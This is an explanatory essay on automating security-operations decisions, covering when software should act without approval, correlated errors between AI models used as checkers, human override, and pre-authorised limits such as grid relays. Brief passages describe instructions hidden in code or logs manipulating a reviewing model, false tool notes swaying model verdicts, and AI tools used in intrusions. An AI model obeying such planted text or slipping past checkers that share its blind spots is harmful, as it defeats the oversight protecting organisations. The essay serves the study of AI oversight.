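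A contest suits automation unusually well. The organisers knew where they had planted the flaws and could check the answers, and a bad fix lost a team points but took no service down. In the act-or-wait rule, C was close to zero. On a live system, a fix can pass every test of the program it repairs and still disrupt another that depends on it, as the update at Hatch did. The results support letting software search for flaws and draft fixes without human approval, but they give much less support for letting it install them. The contest also did not involve containment, where software has to judge whether an intruder is present at all.

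AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, so current systems would probably find more flaws. The number of fixes has also grown. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Organisations that use this software have to decide when to install each update, and attackers can study the same updates to learn what was wrong. In its assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expects AI to increase attacks on systems that their owners haven't updated.

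### The case for autonomous defence

Advocates of autonomous defence start from the mismatch in speed between attacks and human review. Nichols (2026), in *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?*, argues that defenders can't respond effectively if they still depend entirely on review at human speed. Nichols runs the security business at Elastic, which sells tools for SOCs. Aubley's argument rests on the same mismatch. Nichols's claim is easy to accept because it rejects only complete dependence on human review, and hardly anyone thinks that a person should approve every blocked email. It doesn't settle which decisions should still wait for a person.

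TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* proposes agents that use a detailed map of an organisation's own software to find and fix flaws before attackers do. People would concentrate on high-risk changes, while low-risk fixes would go ahead faster. That division is close to the one the act-or-wait rule would produce, but the outcome depends heavily on who decides which changes are low-risk. Engineers at Cloudflare, for example, wrongly thought that switching off an unused testing tool was trivial.

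In July 2026, Britain's NCSC announced plans for Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* quotes the agency's fear that attackers could "move at machine speed", leaving fewer chances to detect and respond to them. The agency said AI had already cut the time attackers need for reconnaissance and finding flaws from weeks to minutes. Computer Weekly reports that "red" agents that look for weaknesses would work with "blue" agents that defend against them, without necessarily needing human intervention.

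Two months later, Dave Chismon, the same agency's chief technology officer for architecture, was much less confident about the near future. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), he argues that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs a working exploit and a way to avoid detection, while a defender who wants to cut off a server also has to consider the people who use it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because ideas for autonomous defence aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

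The act-or-wait rule helps explain this imbalance. An attacker's agent loses very little if it tries the wrong password or crashes a victim's server, so the attacker's C is close to zero and almost any chance of success justifies trying. A defender's agent that crashes the same server harms the organisation it is protecting. Better models can improve the defender's estimate of p, but they don't reduce C. Reducing it requires spare servers, working rollbacks and staff who can restore a service quickly. In *Assume Autonomy*, Ferguson (2026) includes recovery, along with authority and oversight, among the things security leaders should rethink before machine-speed decisions outpace human control.

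### Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, thinks the talk of machine speed is marketing. Fast automated attacks are decades old. In 1988, the Morris worm, a self-copying program, infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. WannaCry spread to between 3 and 16 million computers. Large language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins estimates that one would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes just to process a text as long as his article.

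This history gives good reason to doubt that AI created the problem, but it doesn't support requiring human approval. No approver could have dealt with Slammer in ten minutes. Machines that were already patched, or were behind a firewall that blocked the worm's traffic, were safe without anyone reacting.

He argues mainly for prevention. He thinks many organisations use the SOC as a substitute for securing their networks, when it should be the last line of defence. His example is an intruder who copies stored passwords from one machine and uses them to enter others. Two Windows features make this harder. Credential Guard keeps such secrets where an intruder on the machine can't read them, and LAPS gives each computer its own administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't open the rest. Firewall rules can also stop office machines from connecting to one another, which most of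 them never need to do.

Prevention gives analysts more time to respond to fast attacks. If a compromised laptop holds no useful passwords and can't reach other laptops, an intruder gains much less from an extra half hour on it. If this cuts D from 50 to 5, the laptop's threshold rises from 2% to 17%, and many alerts that would have justified immediate isolation can wait for an analyst. Prevention also reduces the number of intrusions that get far enough to need a response.

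Hutchins wants software to isolate the machine and lock the account immediately when an alert is of a type with few false positives, such as password theft. Most monitoring products can already do this with a simple rule and no generative AI. Staff can reconnect a computer later, he reasons, "but you can't un-ransom a network". He and the vendors he criticises agree that some actions shouldn't wait for a person, but they disagree about whether those actions need AI and whether an organisation should spend additional money on faster reactions or on a network that is harder to attack.

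His reasoning works for disconnecting a laptop, where p is high, C is low and D is high. It is less convincing for locking an account that a payroll program uses to log in, and it doesn't hold for disconnecting a plant control server, because reconnecting the server won't restart the plant.

Some of his evidence about attackers also became outdated quickly. In September 2026, he wrote that attackers weren't adopting AI at scale and that AI-automated attacks were extremely rare. The NCSC's November statement on the months since September makes that view hard to defend. He also relied on a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, even though the network had no active defences. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and on 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in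 AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation.

The security blog flyingpenguin had criticised the same part of his argument in *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*. The post endorses his remedies but objects that he accepts CrowdStrike's breakout times while dismissing its figure of an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled attackers, which comes from the same data. The complaint is only partly fair, because a breakout time is calculated from two timestamps, whereas labelling an attacker "AI-enabled" requires a judgement about tools that the victim never sees. But both figures describe only the intrusions that CrowdStrike encountered.

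flyingpenguin also cites a case that Hutchins left out. In June, researchers published the full session logs of an amateur in Addis Ababa who had used two commercial AI tools to break into at least 14 companies, with prompts as simple as "recon this". An attacker like that is new in one important respect, because the skill came with a subscription. Even so, the NCSC's advice supports Hutchins's remedies. It said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

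### Evidence from live use

Measured results from automatic containment in live networks are scarce. Hutchins gives no figures for how often immediate quarantine stops an intrusion or cuts off an innocent user. The telecom operator that InfoQ described cut its response time by 40%, but a faster response doesn't necessarily reduce losses. The same cut would bring a one-hour response down to 36 minutes, which is still longer than the average breakout time. To judge containment, an organisation needs to know how many isolations were justified, how long the wrongful ones lasted and how far the intruders had already spread.

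A SOC can collect some of this before it lets software act. For a few months, the software could record each isolation it would have made while analysts keep making the decisions, and the team could then compare its choices with what the alerts turned out to be. If the software would have isolated 200 laptops and 10 of them had real intruders, p would be about 5%. Allowing for chance, the true figure would probably lie between 2% and 9%, so even the low end is roughly equal to the laptop's threshold.

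The same exercise is nearly useless for the plant control server. The software would need to make about 32 correct isolations in a row to show with 95% confidence that it is right more than 91% of the time. Few plants will ever experience 32 real attacks on one server, so the evidence would have to come from simulations or from other sites, whose equipment and normal activity may be quite different.

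## Whether another machine could do the checking

If human reviewers are slow and tend to agree with the software, a second machine might do the checking instead. Another AI model, a fixed test or a mathematical proof could catch a detector's mistakes, and none of them gets tired. Ghanem accepts much of this argument. He thinks security needs a check that fails in different situations from the system it checks, and that an organisation has to measure whether it has one, whether the checker is a person or a machine.

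### How errors get past a checker

Ghanem builds on a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985 to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Consider each situation a system might face, such as an alert it has to judge. Let b be the probability that the system makes an error in that situation, and t the probability that the checker misses the error. Writing E for the average over all situations, the probability that an error occurs and escapes is

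P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The first term would be the whole answer if the checker's misses were unrelated to where the errors occur. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when b and t tend to be high in the same situations.

Suppose that 90% of situations are easy and 10% are hard.

| Situations | Share | System's error rate (b) | Checker's miss rate (t) | Errors that escape (b × t) |
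|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Average | | 5.9% | 10.5% | 3.0% |

Multiplying the two average rates predicts that errors will escape in 0.6% of situations. The true figure is 3.0%, about five times as high, and nearly all the escaped errors come from the hard situations.

A checker's average score can therefore be misleading. If this checker caught every error in easy situations, its average miss rate would fall from 10.5% to 6%, but the share of situations that end in an escaped error would stay at about 3.0%. A cruder checker that missed 20% of errors in every situation would have about twice the current average miss rate, yet only 1.2% of situations would end in an escaped error.

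Ghanem proposes measuring a checker's independence by comparing how often it misses the system's own errors with how often it misses errors someone else has planted. In the example, the checker misses 52% of the system's errors but would miss 10.5% of errors planted evenly across situations, a ratio of about 5. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. A higher ratio doesn't prove that the two systems have a common origin, because some situations are hard for any system. To separate the two causes, a SOC would have to try an unrelated checker on the same errors.

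Ghanem expects machine checking to be less reliable when the checker and the system it checks have a common origin. A model trained on code full of a certain flaw may both write that flaw and fail to detect it. He presents this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured the effect across systems that build, defend and test software.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Most of the evidence comes from programming problems and question sets rather than live security decisions. Newer models outperform many of those studied, so the older models' scores are mainly of historical interest. The overlap in their mistakes is more relevant here.

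In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 programmers, working separately from one specification for missile-defence software, had produced programs that often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

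Letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but more than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which two good ones could easily outvote. Voting was much less effective against shared mistakes. The groups that still failed averaged about 416 failed inputs and never had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them contained at least two programs with the same fault.

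Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest value a program must accept, which is a problem for security because attackers deliberately look for unusual inputs.

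Models that judge statements instead of writing code also overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth roughly

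k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

It is unclear whether better models will share more of their mistakes or fewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capability rose. But in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The studies used different tasks and measures, so a SOC can't assume that either trend holds for its own alerts.

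### What a second model adds

The obvious remedy is to buy the checker from a different company. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and found that a checker from another model family generally improved results more than one from the same family, and that models gained least from checking their own work. The benefit was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike.

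*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Its classifiers read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model treated a statement as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. It also depended on each model's own error rate, and choosing a checker from a different family doesn't guarantee that it will be more accurate.

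The two findings may differ because the checkers read different things. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the checker read another model's solution, and models tend to accept solutions that resemble their own. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed statements. A model from a second vendor might therefore help more when it reviews the first model's written investigation than when both models score the same log entries.

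The two models also need different information. In the migration scenario, a second vendor's model that received the same data on the mass renaming, but had no access to the change calendar, would probably also recommend isolating the server. Giving the checking model the calendar could help more than switching to another vendor's model.

Instead of taking a vote, a SOC can let any single checker block an action, so that an error escapes only if every checker misses it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the overlap between pairs of models, though that figure is based on only 17 problems. Giving every checker a veto also increases false alarms. If three independent checkers each object to 5% of correct decisions, about 14% of correct decisions will draw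 at least one objection.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a simple test that can detect some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. The tester shows each model a statement and its opposite in separate requests. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. A SOC could ask both models whether a log-in was malicious and, in a separate request, whether it was harmless. The test can't detect an error when both models consistently give the same wrong answer, so passing it doesn't prove that the models are independent.

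### When a model reads a tool's report

Many security products pass the output of an older scanning tool to a language model for a verdict. The two checks may not be independent, because the model may simply accept the tool's mistakes.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on 916 pairs of program functions, each pair a vulnerable function and its repaired version. They attached notes from a code-analysis tool, some true and some deliberately false. The false notes claimed either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The models could have refuted either kind by reading the code, and a false assurance might even cite a specific line that did something else.

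False assurances did more damage than false alarms. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes but only 64% when given false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In seven other models, false assurances also moved verdicts towards their claims more than false alarms did, although the effect varied considerably. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial were also misled more by a false all-clear than by a false alarm.

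Telling the models to treat the notes sceptically did not work reliably. In a test on new code, Liu and Gao had each model check every note in a separate step, then showed it which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. The other model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. The study covered isolated functions in C and C++, so the size of the effect may differ for security alerts. The result still gives SOCs a reason to check a scanner's all-clears before a model relies on them.

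Attackers can manipulate a model that checks security decisions by writing text for it to read. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human inspection of code, but concedes that a model may miss the kinds of flaw it tends to write and that instructions hidden in a submission could manipulate the reviewing agent. Logs can also carry hidden instructions because they often contain text from outsiders, such as file names or email subjects. The same instruction might manipulate both the model making a decision and the model checking it if both read that text.

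### Tests and proofs

A deterministic check applies fixed rules and gives the same answer every time. A formal proof goes further and shows that a property holds in every case the proof covers. Neither relies on patterns of normal code learned from the same examples as a language model, so Ghanem prefers them wherever they are available. Their main weakness is that they cover only some of what needs checking.

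Blain and Noiseux (2026) show in *Broken by Default* how much coverage can vary. They looked for flaws in AI-written code using a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations. One common flaw occurs when a program calculates how much memory to reserve for n four-byte numbers. If n is 1,073,741,825, the total is too large for 32-bit arithmetic and wraps round to four bytes, so the program writes far beyond the memory it reserved. The solver can find such a value without running the program.

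The solver confirmed 90 flaws in one set of code, and six established tools together missed 88 of them. When the models that had written the code reviewed 89 of the flawed samples, they identified 70 as vulnerable. A model can therefore find flaws that conventional tools miss, even in its own work. But the models reviewed no clean code in this test, and a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the solver-based product, and they chose flaws that the solver could prove. A proof shows that a dangerous value exists, but an attacker may have no way to supply it.

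Other flaws depend on what an organisation intends. A solver can't determine whether a junior employee should be able to read payroll records unless somebody has written down the rule. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested language models on confirmed flaws in Airbnb's own code, including authorisation mistakes of this kind. The best model found 57% of the flaws when it reviewed the changes that had introduced them. A different model did best at searching the existing code, finding 69%. The two tests contained only 40 and 49 flaws, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that learned checkers are useful where fixed rules don't apply. Of the two model families, one was better at working out how an attacker could exploit an oddity, and the other at searching more widely.

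Containment is mostly a problem of this less formal kind. If ordinary work could have produced the same log, the log cannot prove that an intruder is present. A fixed test can still confirm that the server has a working backup or that the calendar shows no migration. Even a full proof rests on assumptions. Ghanem's example is seL4, an operating-system core that researchers have proved matches its specification if the hardware and some supporting software behave as assumed. The proof will not reveal whether the specification permits something harmful.

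### People as checkers

Ghanem argues that a person and a model learn in different ways, so their mistakes should overlap less than those of two similar models. His evidence is indirect. For example, slightly altered images that reliably fool image classifiers influence people mainly when they have very little time to look. He doesn't claim that people make mistakes independently of one another, since they also learn from the same textbooks and find the same problems hard, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

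Kohli's results seem to support him. Groups of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But the comparison favours people. Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct. Kohli also simulated the human groups by drawing from the pool of answers, rather than using fixed teams whose members share habits.

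People can lose whatever independence they have from the machine if they see its verdict first. Ghanem predicts that a reviewer's misses will then overlap more with the machine's errors, and Microsoft's trial comes close to testing this. When the agent had supposedly judged an attack harmless, analysts who saw its verdict were 2.7 times as likely to miss it as those who worked without AI, an effect of automation bias.

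The trial can't show whether people and the agent find the same emails difficult, because the researcher planted the mistakes. To find out, a SOC would need to collect the agent's real errors, mix them with other cases, and give them all to analysts without the agent's verdicts. It could also give the same cases to a second model, then use whichever checker caught more of the agent's errors without taking too long or raising too many false alarms. The model might well be the better checker for some kinds of alert.

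### Deciding, answering and stopping

Ghanem thinks people would still have three functions even with good machine checkers: deciding what the system should do, answering for the results, and having the power to stop it. The reasons for leaving each function to people are of different kinds, so better technology would affect some more than others.

A checker can't find a mistake in the standard it checks against, which is the technical reason for leaving people to decide what the system should do. If the rules say that containment always matters more than keeping the payroll server running, a perfect checker will approve cutting the server off the day before wages are due. The experiment by Ron and colleagues supports this argument less strongly than Ghanem suggests. He points out that failures clustered around hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but the most common mistake was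 using the wrong circle, a programming error that a good test could catch. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity about how to compare angles, but machines can help find ambiguities too, since programs that disagree may point to an unclear requirement.

The stronger reason is moral. Ghanem asks who is entitled to decide, and that doesn't depend on who predicts best. Even if a model learned to forecast the finance director's preferences more accurately than the SOC supervisor can, the people who run the company and those who depend on its payroll would still have a claim to decide which risks it takes with their wages.

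Answering for the results is mainly a legal function at present, and Ghanem acknowledges that he would have to make the argument again if a country changed its law. But there is also a moral reason for a person to answer for them, since software can't make amends. A lower error rate would mean fewer failures, but it would not change who should answer for them.

The power to stop the system has the most technical justification. An attacker who has corrupted a model may also have corrupted every check that relies on it, so the means of stopping the system must not depend on that model. A simple, separate program could trigger the stop instead of a person, as Ghanem accepts. The rule that halts account lockouts after 20 in ten minutes is a small example. Such a program would react faster than an analyst, who could also be persuaded to ignore the limit. Someone must still choose the limit and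 answer for the harm if it is wrong, but those tasks belong to the other two functions. The case for having a person trigger the stop is strongest when nobody anticipated the danger, so no program checks for it, and it unfolds slowly enough for a person to notice.

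## Setting limits in advance instead of approving each action

The cap that stops automatic lockouts after 20 in ten minutes is a small example of a pre-authorised limit. An accountable person decides beforehand which actions software may take alone, on which systems and when, and people then supervise how the software uses that authority. Ghanem proposes such limits for security decisions that can't wait for approval, such as cutting off a machine that is sending data to a thief. The software needs approval for anything outside the limits, and it can't act if there is no time to get it. As a result, it will sometimes be unable to take an action that the act-or-wait rule favours, because nobody thought to authorise it.

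### Five levels and five criteria

Ghanem adapts the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues into five levels for security work.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | May supply information | Decide and act |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
| L2, approved | Prepares an action and carries it out after approval | Approve each action, after forming their own view of the case |
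| L3, bounded | Acts alone within limits set in advance | Can stop it in real time, and check a sample afterwards |
| L4, full autonomy | Acts alone | Learn of it afterwards, if at all |

A person is in the loop at L2 and on the loop at L3. Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are about which level people mean.

Five criteria determine the highest level that an action may reach:

- consequence, or how much harm the action does if it is wrong
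- reversibility, or whether and how quickly staff can undo it
- time-criticality, or whether the decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it
- verifiability, or whether an independent check exists, preferably a fixed test or a proof
- exposure to an adversary, or whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action, and whether the action changes the defences themselves

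An action qualifies for L4 only if it does little harm, can be reversed quickly and automatically, has a good independent check and is hard for an attacker to influence. If it fails one of those conditions, it drops to L3. An urgent action can also qualify for L3 if it is reversible or verifiable. L2 is for actions that are harmful or hard to undo but leave time for a proper review. L1 is for cases that lack a good check and have high consequence or exposure. Some decisions always stay with people, including any change to the limits.

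### Four actions and their levels

The table applies the criteria to four actions. Ghanem rates the first and third, and the other two ratings follow from the criteria.

| Action | Main considerations | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Sort alerts by urgency | Changes nothing on the network | L4 |
| Isolate an office laptop | Urgent, affects one user, quick to undo | L3 |
| Isolate a customer-facing server | Urgent, but may stop a service | L3 if automatic restoration exists and has passed a test, otherwise L2 |
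| Revoke every account | Stops the whole organisation, slow to undo, and an attacker can provoke it | L2 |

The L4 rating for sorting alerts looks too high. When a SOC can open only half its alerts, the sorting software determines which attacks nobody sees. An intruder can also try to make an attack look unimportant. Either weakness would lower the rating to L3, meaning someone would regularly open a sample of the lowest-ranked alerts.

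The rule is also ambiguous. Isolating a laptop is urgent and reversible, which qualifies it for L3. But no independent check can prove that an intruder is present, and an intruder can influence the alerts, so the action also meets the conditions for L1. Ghanem doesn't say which level should apply, although his rating for servers suggests that reversibility takes priority. Each organisation also sets its own thresholds for "low" and "high", so two SOCs could rate the same action differently.

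Under the rule, an urgent action can qualify for L3 because it is verifiable, even if staff can't undo it, but this conflicts with the definition of L3, which covers only reversible actions with bounded consequences. An organisation would be safer following the definition. Ghanem also excludes systems that control physical equipment, where actions are often irreversible, so the levels can't simply be applied to a water company's pumps.

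### Checking a sample instead of approving everything

Ghanem hypothesizes that when there are many actions, setting well-chosen limits and checking a sample of the actions taken within them will catch more mistakes than approving each one. Nobody has tested this directly.

Suppose software takes 480 actions a day and 1% are wrong, or about five mistakes. In eight hours, an analyst can either review every action for approval at a minute each or investigate 24 of them afterwards for 20 minutes each. If the analyst catches 20% of mistakes during approval, that stops about one a day before it does harm. Investigating the sample finds only about one every five days, after the harm is done, even if the analyst catches 90% of the mistakes in it. Sampling would find more mistakes than approval only if approval caught fewer than 4.5% of them. Attention fell almost that low late in the sessions of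 Anthropic's experiment.

Sampling is more likely to work when mistakes share a cause. An analyst with 20 minutes can trace a wrongful isolation to a faulty rule and correct the rule, which prevents all the later mistakes it would have caused. With only one minute, the analyst can do little more than refuse the action. Sampling therefore suits minor mistakes that repeat, but it protects poorly against a rare mistake that shuts down a hospital.

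### Combinations of asset, time, data and response

Kang and colleagues offer a more exact way to write the limits. They borrow the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as on motorways in dry weather. Their version uses four sets: assets (A), time windows (T), levels of data sensitivity (D) and protective responses (P). A combination takes one member from each set, and the limits are a chosen subset of all possible combinations:

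permitted combinations ⊆ A × T × D × P

Five kinds of asset, four kinds of time window, three levels of data sensitivity and seven responses make 420 combinations, such as isolating, during supervised hours, a test machine that holds public data. The table shows Kang and colleagues' example limits.

| Dimension | Software may act alone | Software may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Test machines, accounts confined to a test environment | Customer-facing services, access roles for live systems |
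| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Response | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate a machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy for several customers |

These limits would have prevented the wrongful isolation in the migration scenario, because the software could only have given advice. But an intruder who knows the maintenance schedule could attack while the software can't act alone, so an organisation with such limits would need more analysts on duty during maintenance.

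The example table is easy to read because it treats each dimension separately, but unlike the formal definition, it can't express limits that depend on a combination of dimensions. For instance, an organisation might want software to isolate a particular server at night, when few customers use it, but not by day.

Kang and colleagues also allow temporary exceptions. The software could isolate a live machine that is normally off limits if there is a severe sign of ransomware and a recent check found the relevant systems trustworthy. This is sensible for a real attack, but an intruder who only wants to disrupt the business could imitate ransomware to make the software cut off the machine.

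### Control states and the chance of an override

The software is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person approves them. In the reversible state, it acts alone, but only where staff can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it acts on authority granted in advance, and a person must review the action afterwards. In the halt state, it stops acting and keeps only minimal authority. An alarm, a human override or a corrupted update can move it between states.

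The higher states have stricter requirements. To use the high-impact state, an organisation needs formal authorisation, independent validation and the means to pay for damage. Kang and colleagues also require two people to approve actions that affect identity systems or customer-facing services, so calling that part of the high-impact state "automated" is misleading.

They want organisations to measure human oversight as a probability:

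P_int(s, t) = the probability that a qualified person overrides the software within the time limit, given control state s and time t

A security operations centre (SOC) would estimate the probability that staff can successfully override an action from response times, on-call records and tests of the override channel. If staff succeeded in 19 of 20 daytime drills and 12 of 20 night-time drills, the estimates would be 95% and 60%. These estimates would be rough, because even 20 successes in 20 drills would be compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

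A low figure at night may be a reason to give the software less freedom, since nobody may notice a mistake before morning. But under the act-or-wait rule, the software may need more freedom, because an intruder would also have until morning to act. Which effect is larger depends on the action. Leaving a laptop isolated overnight usually does little harm, while leaving a hospital's appointment server isolated could do a great deal.

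Kang and colleagues suggest counting the oversight test as passed if 95% of overrides happen within the time limit. A SOC that calculated this only from completed overrides would leave out every occasion when nobody answered. The measure also covers speed but not judgement, so an analyst who presses the stop button promptly in drills but accepts every real isolation without reading it would score well.

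### A formula for responsibility

After an incident, Kang and colleagues would score the responsibility of the organisation that deployed the software:

L = α × [action was outside the limits] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [a required safeguard failed]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. The required safeguards are the seven conditions for due care: declared limits, provision for human approval and review, independent evaluation, tamper-evident logs, prompt updates, rehearsed overrides and rollbacks, and incident reports on a fixed schedule. The score doesn't set damages or divide blame among suppliers.

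With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, if software acts outside its limits at night, when P_int is 0.60, and all the safeguards worked, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.62. If the company had set limits broad enough to permit the same action, the score would be 0.12. The formula therefore rewards a company for giving its software more authority. The safeguards reduce this problem, because independent evaluators have to test the software within the declared limits and might object to them, but the formula still needs a term for unreasonable limits.

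The framework requires the software to send its records to the log through a one-way channel. It also requires every playbook for a reversible action to include a rollback that staff have rehearsed, including the order in which to restore dependent systems. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses its authority for that action until a new test succeeds.

Staff must also be able to halt the software through at least two independent channels, because the software's own actions could disable one of them, for example by revoking the account the supervisor uses to log in.

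### The mass lockout

The clock-error scenario from Kang and colleagues tests most of these parts together. Time-based log-in codes usually change every 30 seconds, and the system accepts only codes close to its own time, so a clock error of a few minutes can make it reject everyone's codes. In the scenario, the software mistakes these failures for an attack and revokes everyone's credentials, a power the company had given it.

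A review would first establish that the control state was high-impact, and then that the action was outside the declared limits, which didn't cover clock errors caused by maintenance. But the software couldn't detect that it had left its limits, because it received no signal that maintenance was under way. A limit that exists only in a policy document can help reviewers assign blame afterwards, but it can't stop the software from acting outside it.

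Human oversight also failed because the software referred the matter to a person only after it had acted. Nobody had tested the software with a wrong clock, and it had no limit on how many accounts it could revoke. With the earlier weights and a P_int of zero, the score is at least 0.8.

Kang and colleagues would remove organisation-wide revocation from the software's default authority and require approval for it from both the SOC supervisor and the person in charge of accounts. Any sign of maintenance or a clock error would move the software to the advisory or halt state, where staff could use milder measures such as slowing log-ins, blocking particular sources or asking users for further proof of identity. Asking for further proof would also fail if that proof relied on the same clock. A cap on revocations would work without anyone diagnosing the problem. With 5,000 accounts, a cap of 50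 would have left 99% of them working.

Kang and colleagues tested the framework only on two scenarios they invented, not in a working SOC. In both, the software acts when it should have waited. Neither scenario covers a real attack that begins during maintenance and spreads while the limits keep the software from acting, so the exercise tests the benefits of limits but not the harm they could cause.

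### Protective relays

Electricity grids have used pre-authorised limits for decades. A protective relay measures quantities such as current and voltage, and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect a line when they indicate a fault, according to the *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) from FERC, the US federal energy regulator. A relay can act in less than a tenth of a second, so nobody approves each disconnection. Engineers choose the settings beforehand, and the company that owns the equipment is accountable for them.

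The most common relay on transmission lines divides voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance, which drops sharply in a short circuit because current rises and voltage falls. The relay checks three zones. If the fault is in the nearest 80% of the line, the relay disconnects the line immediately. If the fault is farther away, up to slightly beyond the far end, the relay waits briefly so that a closer one can act first. If the fault is well beyond that, in zone 3, the relay typically waits one or two seconds and serves as a backup in case other equipment fails.

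A relay can make the same kind of mistake as an intrusion detector. If demand doubles the current on a healthy line and the voltage sags by 10%, the apparent impedance falls to 45% of its earlier value. A relay with a long reach can therefore misidentify a very heavily loaded line as a distant short circuit.

This happened on 14 August 2003, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). That afternoon, power lines in Ohio touched untrimmed trees and disconnected, which pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The local utility's alarm system was also out of order. At 16:05:57, a zone 3 relay disconnected the major Sammis-Star line, which had no fault. Within five minutes, similar relays had disconnected 13 other important lines. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down, in a blackout that affected an area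 with about 50 million people.

All of these relays worked according to their settings. The investigators concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly enlarged it and sped it up. Had the relays waited, some of the overloaded lines might have lasted another 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something below them, which might have given operators time to deliberately cut off some customers and save the rest of the network. Automatic equipment could also have cut customers off, but northeast Ohio had none of the kind that responds to low voltage.

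Disconnection also protected lines and generators from damage and separated some regions from the failing part of the grid. Most of New England kept power, partly because fast automatic equipment there reduced demand.

The authorities responded by regulating the relays' settings, since the relays act too fast for a person to approve each action. Under the standard that FERC approved in 2010, owners choose among 13 ways of setting these relays. One is to set a relay so that it never disconnects a line carrying up to 150% of its highest seasonal rating. The standard exempts protection that acts slowly enough to give operators at least 15 minutes to respond. A good limit can therefore give people time to use their judgement as well as replace it. But the rule did not become binding until more than six years after the blackout.

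### How often the settings are wrong

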